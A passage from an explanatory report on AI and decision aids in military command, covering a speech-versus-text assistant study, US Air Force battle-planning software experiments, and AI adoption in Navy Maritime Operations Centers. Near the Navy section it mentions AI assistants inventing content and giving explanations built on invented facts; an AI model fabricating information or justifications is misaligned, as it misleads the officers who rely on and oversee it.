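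The aid gave participants instructions as text across their view, as speech, or as both. Yu and colleagues do not describe a language model, so the aid prompted people but could not answer their questions. Each participant did one five-minute scenario in each condition, in varying order.

| Aid | Average performance score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.75 |
| Text | 80.74 |
| Text and speech | 82.31 |
| Speech | 86.64 |

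Participants performed better with every form of the aid than with none, and significantly better with speech alone than with either version that included text. The researchers attribute this to the task, which already keeps the eyes busy. Some participants called the text distracting, and one did not remember seeing it. The prompts were instructions for the scored tasks, so part of the gain measures whether participants followed them. The study did not test wrong prompts.

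Workload did not change, whether measured by the NASA-TLX, heart rate or skin response. Yu and colleagues conclude that novices lacked the insight to notice how much harder the task was without help. However, participants rated the scenario without an aid as the most difficult, and 45% picked speech as the most helpful form, which suggests that they did notice. Lack of insight also wouldn't explain why heart rate and skin response showed no difference. Perhaps the prompts reminded people of tasks they would otherwise have forgotten, so that they got more done with the same effort, much like the Dutch officers. Simulator sickness may also have masked differences, because average sickness scores rose from 5.7 after the first scenario to 72.5 after the fourth.

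Having the CAE assistant speak the next step aloud could work for one person at a quiet desk, but a tactical action officer already listens to several voice circuits. In the US Navy's noise experiment, officers looked less at their displays when listening became difficult. Spoken advice might therefore distract the officer from a radio message instead of from the map.

### Air force planners against software

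Other tests have measured the quality of machine-made plans more directly than the CAE study did. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH on software that generates courses of action. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff in the second experiment took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking targets, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An Air Force colonel quoted by DefenseScoop said the software and the human staff had about the same error rate.

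Whether such speed helps depends on how long the plans take to check. If a planner needed more than 96 seconds to check each of ten machine-made plans, checking them all would take longer than the staff took to write three. Software that ranks its plans reduces the checking needed, but only if the ranking is good.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans in the third experiment were viable, compared with 48% of those by military personnel from the US, Canada and the UK. The personnel took about 19 minutes. One of the problems was to protect a disabled Navy ship. The best tool came from one of six companies, which had cleaned and reformatted the briefing documents for its software, while the people had to remember about 20 pages. Most of them had trained for air operations and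 were dealing with unfamiliar problems. The result is still strong evidence that software can produce sound plans, but it doesn't show how well an officer chooses among them or whether the officer would spot the 3% that fail.

### AI in the US Navy's Maritime Operations Centers

The US Navy is introducing this kind of software at its Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters that direct its fleets. Staff there work above the level of a single ship's operations room and usually have more time than a crew under attack. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza told a conference on 20 April 2026 that AI in the centers would in future anticipate an adversary's actions and recommend courses of action to commanders (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*). At the same event, Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner said three uses of AI were already active there: generating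 courses of action, making sense of large amounts of data, and automatic exchanges between machines (GovCIO Media, 2026, *Inside the Navy’s Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers*). Both statements can be true if some centers already use a tool that the Navy has yet to make routine.

BryerJoyner has also said that the Navy is still working out which AI tools are ready for use and which need more evaluation. In GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, she names invented content as a top concern and says that staff must understand how the AI arrived at a recommendation. That is difficult with a language model, because its explanation is also generated text. The CAE assistant could give reasons for its advice on request, but those could just as easily be based on an invented entrance.

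MeriTalk's *Navy Targets Full Certification of Fleet MOCs by 2027* (2026) reports that the Navy wants to certify all ten fleet maritime operations centers (MOCs) by 2027, and Vernazza has announced a manual that will cover the use of AI in them. Oliverio's *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the Pentagon opened a version of ChatGPT to its staff in August 2026. This version handles information only up to the controlled unclassified level, so it cannot be used for most live tactical data.

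The Navy does not appear to have published any test of how staff at the centers use AI recommendations. The closest evidence comes from Global 21, a wargame that the US Naval War College ran for the Pacific Fleet with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Analysts fed the game's data to several AI tools, including language models, according to *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk. (The paper uses "SI", for "super intelligence", because a government order of September 2026 replaced the term "AI" in official documents.) The tools struggled to identify which individual player decisions mattered, combine information from different sources and separate important developments from noise. Compton and colleagues conclude that the tools have improved but are not yet sufficient.

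The users in Global 21 were analysts studying the game, so their experience is weak evidence about commanders under pressure. But the analysts kept the software's findings separate from their own until they compared the two. Staff at a Maritime Operations Center could do the same by drafting a course of action before looking at the software's. The Navy would then learn how often the two differ, and the staff would keep practising their own judgement, as people did with the version of Cognitive Shadow that waited for their decision.
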